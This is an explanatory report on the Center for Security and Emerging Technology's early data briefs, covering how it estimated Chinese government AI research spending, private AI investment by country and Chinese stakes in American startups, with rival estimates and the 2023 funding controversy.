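# CSET's first data briefs, 2019–2020: AI investment, talent and Chinese R&amp;D spending

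## What was CSET, and why did it start by counting?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. It opened in January 2019 and focused on artificial intelligence for its first two years. In that time its researchers published several short papers, each built on a dataset. They estimated how much China's government spent on AI research, and examined where private investors put their money and whether foreigners who earned AI degrees at American universities stayed in the United States. CSET labeled some of these papers "data brief" and others "issue brief" or something else, but this report calls them all data briefs because they are the same kind of paper.

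### The grant and the people

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave $55 million over five years to fund CSET. It explained its reasons on a public grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Georgetown said the grant would create the largest center in the United States for AI and policy.

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the American intelligence services. His head of data science, Dewey Murdick, had managed programs at IARPA and been chief analytics officer within the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Helen Toner, director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI while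 living in Beijing. By July 2019, CSET was a group of thirty, according to the podcast episode *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The staff could read Chinese budget documents and write the code to search them, which partly explains what CSET did first.

Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow. It thought the effects would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee, so good advice to policymakers might be very valuable. Its other reason was less usual for the backer of a national-security think tank. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, whose report *Technology Roulette* argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. A country with the most advanced technology can still have accidents with it. It can also face what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from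 a whole system rather than from any one part, such as arms races and crises in which each side feels it must use its weapons or lose them. Open Philanthropy wrote that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

The same page lists the grant's risks. People understood advanced AI so poorly that the grant might come too early to produce useful advice. CSET might also bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, and Open Philanthropy thought that heavy government involvement at that date could do harm. The grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and the funder would need to reconsider its support if he left, which he did after little more than two years. Open Philanthropy still called the grant "an excellent bet" within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. CSET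 staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is a public case for the grant rather than a private appraisal.

Matheny complained at the launch that demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply". That did not oblige CSET to begin with statistics, but its first topics, as Friedman reported in *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center*, included scientific and industrial competitiveness and the movement of talent and knowledge. These are largely matters of quantity, and the figures then circulating in Washington were poor. One was an Air Force general's estimate, which had no published method, that China would spend at least $70 billion on AI by 2020.

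Comparing American and Chinese totals is in some tension with the reasoning of CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, which thought officials were too fond of the contest between the two countries. The best defense is probably that officials were already making such comparisons, and that an official who greatly overestimates a rival's spending will compete harder.

### How the estimates work

The briefs cover different subjects but follow much the same procedure. The researchers took existing government budgets, grant databases, immigration files and commercial listings of investment deals, and decided which entries counted as AI. Where the records were incomplete, they made assumptions and stated them, and they rated their confidence in their findings. Some of the datasets took a lot of work to assemble. For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), CSET collected career data on 2,000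 recent AI PhDs and analyzed 43,000 immigration records.

The briefs deal with spending on research and development (R&D) and on finished equipment, which commentators often confuse. R&D consists of basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind; applied research, which seeks it for a practical end; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to create new products and processes. Buying finished equipment is not R&D, but budgets seldom separate the two. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) gives the example of an AI-enabled surveillance system, for which one sum may cover development, purchase, communications equipment and wages.

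Equity investment is money paid for ownership of a company. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* (September 2020) used the term to cover venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions. A company may spend its investors' money on research, or on sales staff and rent, so adding equity investment to R&D spending gives a total that measures neither.

Deciding what counts as AI is harder than either definition, and researchers usually do it with a list of keywords. Acharya and Arnold tried two lists on the National Key R&D Programs, Chinese state programs that fund applied research and development through open calls for proposals. The 40 calls they had described 594 sub-projects.

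| | Strict list | Generous list |
|---|---|---|
| Words that qualify a sub-project | "AI", "artificial intelligence", "data mining"; "intelligent" or "smart" together with "system" or "control"; names of AI methods | "AI", "intelligent", "smart", "robot", "autonomous" and their variants, in the description of the sub-project or of its parent program |
| Sub-projects counted as AI | 22 | 85 |
| Share of all sub-projects | 3.7% | 14.3% |
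| Share of funds, if each sub-project in a program gets an equal part | 3% | 13% |

The same documents yield nearly four times as much AI under the broad list as under the strict one. Both lists are reasonable, but the broad one includes robotics and "smart" infrastructure, where much of the money probably went on hardware. The strict one included terms such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning", which produced no hits because the short Chinese descriptions did not name techniques. Its matches therefore depended mostly on whether officials had used a few general words. Multiplying such a share by a national budget carries most of this uncertainty into the spending estimate.

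The following year, CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared three methods of identifying AI articles in the scientific literature of 2010 to 2019. A keyword search found 1.08 million. A method from the publisher Elsevier, which uses machine learning to weigh the keywords, found 1.42 million. CSET's own model, trained to recognize AI research from the subject tags that scientists give their papers on the preprint server arXiv, found 1.73 million. Only 18.8 percent of the articles found by at least one method were found by all three.

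The choice of definition matters for policy because it can change which country appears to be ahead. Using their own definition, Murdick and colleagues found that China had passed the United States in its share of the most-cited AI articles in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organization in Seattle, had projected that this would happen in 2025, but it used a different definition and different rules for assigning articles to countries and ranking them. Murdick and colleagues reported that their model outperformed the alternatives by a wide margin. However, they tested it on arXiv articles after training it on arXiv's tags, which gave it some of that advantage. Their advice to policymakers, to ask what an analyst has included as AI and how, was sounder than any one of the counts.

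CSET used confidence ratings to acknowledge all this while still giving an answer. The ratings run from low through moderate to high, with steps between. American intelligence agencies attach similar ratings to their judgments, and several of CSET's founders came from the intelligence community. *Tracking AI Investment* rates each of its seven main findings. The researchers had high confidence that private investors put little money directly into national-security applications, but only low to moderate confidence that Chinese investors abroad choose much the same kinds of AI company as other investors do. The ratings do not correspond to probabilities. They are more useful as a guide to how robust the findings are, since CSET expected its basic findings, especially the high-confidence ones, to survive a change of method or assumptions.

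### The papers

These are the main quantitative papers of the period, with the label that CSET gave each:

- September 2019: *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, by Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (policy and research agenda)
- December 2019: *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (report)
- December 2019: *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (issue brief)
- June 2020: *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (issue brief)
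- June 2020: *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, by Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (data brief)
- September 2020: *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, by Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (data brief)
- September 2020: *Tracking AI Investment* (report)
- October 2020: *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector*, by Mutis (data brief)

CSET also did early work on computer chips, and Matheny spoke to Congress about microelectronics, among other topics, in September 2020, according to CSET's *House Budget Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

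### Channels to government

CSET meant its numbers for officials. Its founding goals included writing briefings that gave policymakers practical options and preparing its own people for government work.

Matheny, CSET's director, also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018 to review what AI meant for American security. Congressional leaders, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department chose its 15 members, and Inside Defense reported that Matheny was the choice of Richard Burr, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee. The commission drew on CSET's research and went on to make proposals about immigration, one of CSET's main subjects. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired the commission, made light of such overlaps at an event that the Bipartisan Policy Center recorded as *An AI National Strategy for Congress*.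 He said that two of his commissioners had ties to CSET and to another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and added "big surprise there". He also thought that too few people were having the conversation.

Testimony was the more public route. In June 2019 Toner appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. CSET's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* records that she described how loosely targeted restrictions on AI could harm the United States and stressed the value of a strategic immigration policy. In his testimony to the House Budget Committee, which CSET published as *Preparing the U.S. Economy for an AI Future Through Wise Policy Choices*, Matheny introduced himself as both CSET's director and a member of the NSCAI.

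In March 2021 Matheny joined the Biden White House, holding three technology and security posts at once, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security at the White House. Murdick took over at CSET, and Toner succeeded him in September 2025.

Open Philanthropy was supposed to reconsider its funding when Matheny left. Whether or not it did, it gave CSET more money. It had already added $8 million in January 2021, and its grants database lists a further $38.9 million over three years in August, which brings its three grants to about $102 million. CSET reported the increase as $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and it listed the White House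 and the NSCAI among those that had cited its research.

### The criticism of 2023

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon (2023) criticized this closeness to government in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused on Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had also given tens of millions of dollars directly to think tanks. Bordelon wrote that CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy and that CSET's experts had testified about existential risks from AI. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had earlier written several of CSET's talent papers.

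The critics Bordelon quoted said the network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called its concerns "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". The critics also objected to conflicts of interest. Raji argued that licenses for advanced AI, which some people in the network favored, would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the original CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would not see these conflicts because "it's all kind of hidden".

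Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic, and that the proposed rules would burden the big companies most. He would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon's fellows since its first grant of about $3 million. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers stressed present harms. By then Matheny was chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman,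 said its rules kept funders from influencing its findings.

Four days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That goes too far, since Horizon named its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants to CSET. Bordelon's article is only indirectly relevant to the data briefs. He disputed none of their figures, and the charge of dwelling on the apocalypse doesn't fit papers about Chinese budgets, venture capital and visas well. The concern about dependence on one donor is fairer. A funder can influence what a think tank chooses to count without interfering with any of its estimates, and a promise of independent findings does not remove that influence.

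## How much was the Chinese government spending on AI research in 2018?

In July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the U.S. Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, said that China's "total spending for artificial intelligence systems" had been $12 billion in 2017 and that she expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. As quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, she did not mention research or public money, so her figures could cover all public and private spending on AI in China, including equipment such as cameras and servers.

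Jamieson invited her audience to compare the figures with American spending. Pawlyk (2018), in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, compared them with the "hundreds of millions" that the Pentagon was spending. A year later, two writers in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned for AI research and development in fiscal 2020, an example that Acharya and Arnold quote. Both articles compared a whole country's spending with a single department's budget.

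Others arrived at large totals from the announcements of Chinese officials. In February 2019 CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security, published a paper that put Chinese state spending on AI "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". It noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion RMB, or about $14.7 billion. (RMB is the renminbi, China's currency, also called the yuan.)

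In a brief published in December 2019, Acharya and Arnold tried to determine how much China's central and local governments together spent on AI research and development in 2018.

### From the national budget to an AI figure

China's Ministry of Finance reported 832.7 billion RMB ($120.7 billion) of public spending on science and technology in 2018. Three lines in its accounts, corresponding to basic research, applied research and experimental development, add up to 436.7 billion RMB. The accounts have no separate line for AI, so Acharya and Arnold chose a well-documented program as a proxy for each kind of research, estimated what share of that program was AI, and applied that share to the whole budget line.

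To estimate AI's share of basic research funding, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's largest funder of basic research. A keyword search of its 2018 grants in Dimensions, a database of research grants, found 1,268 on AI, worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the money. In the NSFC's own accounts of its main grant program, "AI" made up 1.2 percent, and "AI" and "automation" together made up 3.2 percent. Acharya and Arnold settled on 1 to 3 percent.

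Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs as a proxy for applied research and experimental development. The strict keyword test had put AI's share of the programs' funds at 3 percent, and the generous test had put it at 13 percent. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because the generous test was broad.

Estimating military research spending took more guesswork. The ministry's total included 308.8 billion RMB that it did not assign to any budget line. In a study of the central government's 2011 accounts, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had interpreted a similar gap as defense spending and estimated that 57.5 percent of it went to R&D. Acharya and Arnold rounded this to 60 percent and applied it to the unexplained sum, which gave about 185 billion RMB. They had no evidence of how much of that went to AI, so they assumed that AI's share of military R&D fell within the same range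 as its share of civilian R&D.

| | Budget, 2018 | AI share | AI spending | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion RMB | 1–3% | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion RMB | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Defense R&D | 60% of 308.8 billion RMB | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

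Most of the total comes from the second row, where the evidence is thin. The estimate for a budget of 371.8 billion RMB is based on calls offering 13.6 billion. Those calls date from October 2018 to August 2019, so much of their money probably belonged to later years. Even the lower figure in the defense row treats all the unexplained money as military, which Acharya and Arnold thought highly unlikely, so the row is not a true range. They did find some support for an AI share of a few percent, though not from spending data. AI keywords appeared in 3.2 percent of Chinese academic articles published in 2018, and in the names or descriptions of fewer than a tenth of 230 state key laboratories.

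Acharya and Arnold asked readers to treat the sum as only a rough order of magnitude and not to cite its components separately. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the government had probably spent a few billion dollars, with an upper limit closer to $10 billion.

### Why tens of billions was unlikely

Acharya and Arnold concluded with moderate to high confidence that the figure was not in the tens of billions of dollars. China reported about $63 billion in public R&D spending for 2018. Spending $20 billion on AI would have used nearly a third of that, while the government was also investing heavily in many other technologies. Jamieson's figure of $70 billion for 2020 was more than the entire 2018 budget. Adding $27 billion, Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate for military research, raises the 2018 total to about $90 billion, and $20 billion would still be more than a fifth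 of it.

Acharya and Arnold doubted that China was hiding most of its research spending, because the government was pressing for more R&D and officials had more reason to overstate spending than understate it. The ministry's R&D total for 2017 was also within about 13 percent of a separate figure from the National Bureau of Statistics, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) accepts.

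### The guidance funds

The most striking Chinese announcements concerned guidance funds. A central or local government puts some capital into a fund and seeks much more from private investors and state-owned companies, and the fund then buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand of these funds, with fundraising targets totaling over $1.7 trillion. The two commitments of 100 billion RMB that impressed CNAS were probably the AI funds of Tianjin and Shanghai.

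Acharya and Arnold left these funds out of their total because the funds make equity investments, which are not R&D spending. Including them would also require counting American equity investment, and Acharya and Arnold expected that comparison to favor the United States.

A fund's target is a poor guide to what it spends. One fund in Hubei province hoped to attract 1 trillion RMB, about a third of the province's annual economic output. Shanghai's AI fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its intended $15 billion. Most funds also expect to spread their investments over up to ten years.

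Because commentators relied so heavily on these funds, Acharya and Arnold made a separate, rough estimate of their AI spending. They listed 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, and assumed the funds had raised a third of that, or $209 billion. They also assumed the funds invested a fifth of their capital each year, as China's unusually fast "Big Fund" for computer chips had done, which gave about $40 billion. If 5 to 20 percent of that went to AI, the funds spent $2 billion to $8 billion on it in 2018. Acharya and Arnold chose generous assumptions and suspected the true figure was lower.

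### A stricter count

In February 2020 the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a federally funded research center, published a rival count, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Its project leader, Thomas Colvin, had commented on a draft of CSET's brief. The team tried to measure how much Chinese spending could fairly be compared with U.S. federal spending on civilian AI research. They included only money that came from the central government, went to R&D, went mainly to AI, and was likely to materialize. They defined AI as the U.S. government does in its research budget, which excludes projects that belong mainly under another heading, such as robotics or large-scale data management.

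By this standard, Colvin and colleagues found $138 million in spending for 2018. The NSFC supplied $32 million, the Key Programs $24 million, and a new state "Megaproject" for AI $82 million. The comparable American budget request for fiscal 2020 was $654 million. They called the $138 million a lower bound, which it surely is for Chinese AI research as a whole. But the Megaproject portion may be too high for 2018 alone, because the Megaproject's budget covered several years and they had to assume that its 16 research tasks received equal shares.

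The two teams differed most over the Key Programs. Colvin and colleagues examined 1,216 projects worth some 22 billion RMB, about 60 percent more money than CSET had examined. They too began with a keyword search, which found 61 projects, but then they read the descriptions. Many of the 61 mentioned artificial intelligence but had little or nothing to do with it. Only 11 were mainly AI research, and these accounted for 0.7 percent of the money, compared with CSET's 3 to 13 percent. Another 33 fell into related categories. Including them raises the share to about 3.5 percent, close to CSET's strict figure, so a good part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI rather than what China was funding.

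If AI's share of applied research and development spending is 0.7 percent rather than CSET's 3 to 10 percent, the estimate for that category falls from between $1.6 billion and $5.4 billion to about $380 million. With CSET's figures for basic research and its lowest figure for defense added, the total is somewhat less than $1 billion.

Colvin and colleagues would not endorse that sum either, because they objected to any extrapolation. The NSFC and the Key Programs accounted for only about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on civilian R&D. These programs were among the most transparent, and the team thought it unlikely that anyone could examine the other 90 percent as closely. Both teams had also picked programs they knew included AI, which could bias any generalization. The STPI team concluded that no estimate of China's national total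 would be credible enough to compare with the U.S. total.

This is a strong objection to "a few billion dollars" as a measurement. Depending on the definition, the figure could be under one billion, and nobody outside the Chinese government could check. But the objection doesn't weaken CSET's other conclusion, that China was not spending tens of billions, because that depends on the size of the whole research budget and not on any program's AI share. Choosing programs known to contain AI would, if anything, make an estimate too high. For spending to reach $20 billion, AI's share of the unexamined budget would have to be several times its share of the programs CSET picked.

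The teams' estimates for guidance funds were fairly close. Colvin and colleagues reasoned that the funds could not have invested more in AI companies than all venture investors in China combined, so they put the maximum at about $6 billion.

### How people read the estimate

Journalists quickly covered the brief. MIT Technology Review used it to dispute the $70 billion figure, which it said had helped feed fears in Washington of losing an AI arms race. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* noted that the brief's estimate, if accurate, would weaken some arguments for more American investment. It added that the NSCAI had said a month earlier that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

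MIT Technology Review also inferred that the United States might be outspending China on military AI, because most Chinese AI money seemed to go to civilian research while most of the planned American AI budget was for defense. The magazine later corrected the article to make it more cautious about Chinese military spending. The correction was right, because Acharya and Arnold had no evidence of the share of Chinese military research spending that went to AI and had used the civilian share instead. Their figures therefore could not show how China divided its AI research between military and civilian work.

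The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) dismissed the distinction between military and civilian AI spending, arguing that software for fashion shopping can be adapted to aim missiles. That argument has some merit, but adapting the software for military use still costs money. The article also said that, according to CSET, China was probably outspending the United States on AI research overall, but CSET had found only that China was probably not outspending it *dramatically*.

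The STPI team examined CSET's method in detail under a contract with the National Science Foundation. Calls to catch up with China continued, and in its final report of March 2021 the NSCAI urged the federal government to spend billions on AI or risk falling behind (The Washington Times, 2021). CSET's estimate does not refute that advice, since a government may have good reasons to outspend a rival whose spending is similar to its own.

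### What the Chinese military was buying

In 2021, CSET revisited Chinese military spending on AI with better evidence. Its researchers, including Ryan Fedasiuk, reviewed more than 18,300 public contracts that the People's Liberation Army and state-owned defense companies had awarded in 2020. According to the South China Morning Post, they estimated that the Chinese military spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI-related technology. The purchases included systems to identify undersea vehicles, track American ships and wargame operations against Taiwan.

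The newspaper reported that China could be spending as much as the United States on military AI, or more, which is nearly the opposite of what MIT Technology Review had suggested in 2019. CSET cited earlier studies that put Pentagon spending in 2020 at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, with a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. China is ahead if the American total excludes those systems, but probably behind if it includes them.

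The top of the new range matches Acharya and Arnold's $2.7 billion upper limit for defense, but this is a coincidence. Their estimate was for research, whereas the new range also includes equipment and, because it comes from public contracts, leaves out secret ones.

### Estimates since 2025

The closest thing to an update is *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, which the security company Recorded Future published in May 2025. The company looked at the NSFC, three AI-focused institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the AI Megaproject, state key laboratories and other channels, and estimated with low confidence that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on R&D that is likely to be AI-related. That is roughly level with the $2.8 billion in the American civilian budget for fiscal 2025, though Recorded Future thought the American figure was probably higher.

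This is similar to CSET's answer for 2018, but it leaves out local governments, which CSET included, so the similarity does not mean that spending stayed flat. The Chinese budget for all science and technology was 1.24 trillion RMB in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That is about 50% more than in 2018. If AI's share had not changed, CSET's range would now be roughly $3 billion to $12 billion, but the share has probably grown.

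Total Chinese government R&D spending, which sets an upper limit on government AI spending, has also risen. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it reached $133 billion in 2023. That figure adjusts for China's lower prices, which makes it larger than a conversion at market rates would, so it is not directly comparable with the $63 billion for 2018. Even so, the argument that ruled out tens of billions in AI spending for 2018 is weaker today.

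Estimates for guidance funds are much higher than CSET's. Recorded Future calculated an average of about $16.7 billion a year since 2013, based on a National Bureau of Economic Research finding that such funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms by 2023. This includes private partners' money and relies on a very broad definition of an AI firm. In March 2025 China announced another national fund with a target of 1 trillion RMB, which Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, put at $138 billion in testimony to a House committee. The fund is meant to run for twenty years and will also invest in fields such as quantum science and energy, so even if it meets its target, it will have about $7 billion a year for all of them.

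The largest current figures are for infrastructure. VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* cites a Bank of America projection of $84 billion to $98 billion for 2025, $56 billion of it public, and describes this as spending on "AI development programs". The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* gives the bank's $98 billion as capital expenditure, which covers things like data centers and chips. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that the Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects $139 billion of such spending from 13 listed Chinese companies in 2026. The state may soon add to this corporate spending. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* mentions a plan, still under discussion in 2026, to invest about 2 trillion RMB over five years in a national network of AI data centers. That is some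 $55 billion a year, several times more than any of these estimates of Chinese state spending on AI research, but it would pay for computing capacity.

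## Was China overtaking the United States in private AI investment?

China also seemed to be pulling ahead in private investment. The World Economic Forum (2018) published an article stating that two-thirds of global AI investment was going to China. The South China Morning Post gave China 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI startups in 2017 and the United States 38 percent. ABI Research, a market research firm, found a narrower Chinese lead for the same year, with $4.9 billion for Chinese startups and $4.4 billion for American ones, according to ATM Marketplace. The Chinese startups raised their money in 19 deals and the American startups in 155, so the average Chinese deal was about nine times as large.

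In September 2020 Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang published a much larger count, CSET's *Tracking AI Investment*. They found that the United States was well ahead in 2019 and that China's boom had ended.

### How CSET counted

The team used two commercial databases of companies and deals, Crunchbase and Refinitiv, to find for-profit companies that were not traded on a stock exchange and that either sold products relying significantly on AI or made hardware designed for it. State-owned companies could qualify. As Mutis explains, the team searched the company descriptions in both databases for AI keywords and combinations of keywords. In January 2020 this produced a list of 5,300 companies, about 2,600 of them American. Because the method depends on the descriptions, it can include a company that only advertises AI and miss one that uses AI without mentioning it.

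The team then added up equity investment in these companies, including mergers and acquisitions, from 2015 to late 2019. Companies often keep the price of a deal confidential, so CSET gave two totals, one for disclosed prices only and one that also included estimates for the rest. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, a later online tool, describes the estimation method and cites the 2020 report for details. CSET replaces each missing price with the median for deals at a similar stage, in the same country and year. For example, if the median early-stage round in Chinese AI companies in 2018 had been $10 million, a similar round with no disclosed price would count as $10 million. Using the median keeps a few huge deals from inflating the estimate, but the result may still be too high if companies announce large rounds more readily than small ones.

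CSET assigned each investing organization to the country where it was headquartered, and each fund to the country where its managing firm was headquartered. A San Francisco fund with mostly Chinese backers therefore counted as American.

### The boom and the fall

For 2019, CSET found nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment worldwide in more than 3,100 deals. American companies received 64 percent of the money, and the team had moderate to high confidence that the American market was the largest. Arnold gave figures by country in a Brookings article based on the report, *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*. The percentages in brackets show growth since 2015.

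| Companies based in | Disclosed investment, 2019 | With estimates for undisclosed deals | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.2 billion (194%) | $47.5 billion (228%) | 1,412 (36%) |
| China | $5.4 billion (71%) | $7.2 billion (102%) | 297 (324%) |
| Israel | $3.1 billion (1,109%) | $5.6 billion (1,765%) | 141 (110%) |
| United Kingdom | $1.7 billion (189%) | $2.6 billion (130%) | 259 (82%) |

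The estimates nearly double the American total but add only about a third to the Chinese total. They widen the American lead from 4.6 to 1 on disclosed deals to 6.6 to 1.

Disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell to what CSET called near-2015 levels, though it was still 71 percent higher than in 2015. These growth rates imply about $3 billion in 2015 and $16 billion in 2017. Arnold's figures also imply that investment in American companies averaged between $16 billion and $20 billion a year from 2016 to 2018. Chinese investment may therefore have been close to the American level in 2017. People who said China was overtaking the United States had some basis for that year, but they mistook an exceptional year for a trend. The World Economic Forum's two-thirds figure is harder to reconcile with CSET's data.

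The trade press also described the cooling but dated it somewhat later. Li (2019), in AVCJ's *China AI*, reported that private equity and venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies had risen 3,500 percent in three years, to about $5 billion in 2018. A later article in the same journal reported that SenseTime, China's largest AI developer, had raised nothing since taking in more than $2 billion in 2018 and had cut its target valuation from $10 billion to $8.5 billion.

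China's share was also significantly lower because CSET counted mergers and acquisitions. Outside China, acquisitions may have been worth more than venture capital over the five years. But the buyer in an acquisition pays the company's previous owners, and the company itself may get nothing to spend. Leaving acquisitions out gives a better measure of how much money startups had for building products, and makes the American lead smaller.

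In 2015 American companies had about 15 deals for every Chinese one, and by 2019 they had fewer than five. Over the same period their lead in disclosed value grew from 2.7:1 to 4.6:1. CSET's statement that there was little evidence of China narrowing the gap is right about the value of deals but not about their number.

### What the companies did

Chinese investment was more concentrated than U.S. investment in transportation, security and biometrics, and arts and leisure. Security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition, took 13 percent of disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2019, compared with 7 percent in the United States. The dollar amounts were similar, at $5.6 billion in China and $6.1 billion in the United States. Companies focused on military, public safety and government work attracted very little investment in either country, with $623 million in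 the United States and $26 million in China.

In October 2020 Mutis sorted by industry the 1,300 American companies on CSET's list that had a standard industry code. Of these, 59 percent were information businesses (mostly software publishers), 24 percent were in professional services and 10 percent were in manufacturing. Manufacturers outnumbered finance and insurance companies by seven to one, and he advised policymakers to pay more attention to manufacturers.

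### Chinese investors in American startups

American officials also worried that Chinese investors might use stakes in startups to acquire sensitive technology. CSET found that disclosed Chinese investors took part in only 2 percent of investments in American AI companies in 2019, down from a peak of 5 percent in 2016. It had moderate confidence in its broader finding that Chinese investors played a minor role outside China.

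Five months later another CSET brief gave a rather different impression. Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021), in *From China to San Francisco*, examined 177 leading American AI startups, which they took from lists by Forbes and the data company CB Insights. China, including Hong Kong, was the most common foreign location of the startups' investors. It was home to 5 percent of them, about twice the share of Japan or the United Kingdom. The brief compared these startups with two other groups:

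| | Leading US AI startups | Leading US startups in other industries | All US AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the group | 177 | 151 | 3,029 |
| Chinese share of investors | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Companies with at least one Chinese investor | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Funding rounds with a Chinese investor | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Share of money raised in those rounds | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The percentages differ because they count different things. If one of a startup's twenty investors is a Chinese fund that joins one of its five rounds, Chinese investors make up 5 percent of the investors and took part in 20 percent of the rounds, but the startup counts as having a Chinese investor. The last row of the table counts the whole value of any round that a Chinese investor joined, because investors rarely disclose their individual contributions. A Chinese fund that puts $1 million into a $100 million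 round adds $100 million to the figure, so 15 percent is much more than the known Chinese share of the money.

The two papers also covered different deals. The 2 percent figure covers one year, after Chinese participation had fallen, and includes acquisitions. Kagan and colleagues excluded acquisitions and counted all earlier rounds, most of them since 2017.

CSET did find significantly more Chinese interest in leading AI startups than in other leading startups, but couldn't tell whether the investors wanted profit, technology or both. Some of the companies were only partly American. Of the three with the most Chinese investors, Pony.ai began in both China and California, while TuSimple and Kneron split their operations between China and the United States.

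### What the count leaves out

Equity investment in private companies is only part of commercial AI. CSET's figures exclude publicly traded companies such as Alphabet and Amazon, companies' internal R&D spending, and government grants. China's guidance funds buy equity, but CSET could count their stakes only if the databases recorded the deals. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, Haag (2025) argues that private investment is a poor measure of Chinese AI funding because local governments do so much of the investing.

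CSET found that the databases also fail to identify many Chinese AI companies. For *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) used language models to search 235,000 Chinese-language documents for organizations active in AI. Human reviewers confirmed 888 companies among the results. Crunchbase listed 86 percent of these but labeled or described only 15 percent as AI companies. PEData, a Chinese database, had similar results. When the researchers checked 40 of the 704 companies that neither database linked to AI, 28 appeared to do meaningful AI work.

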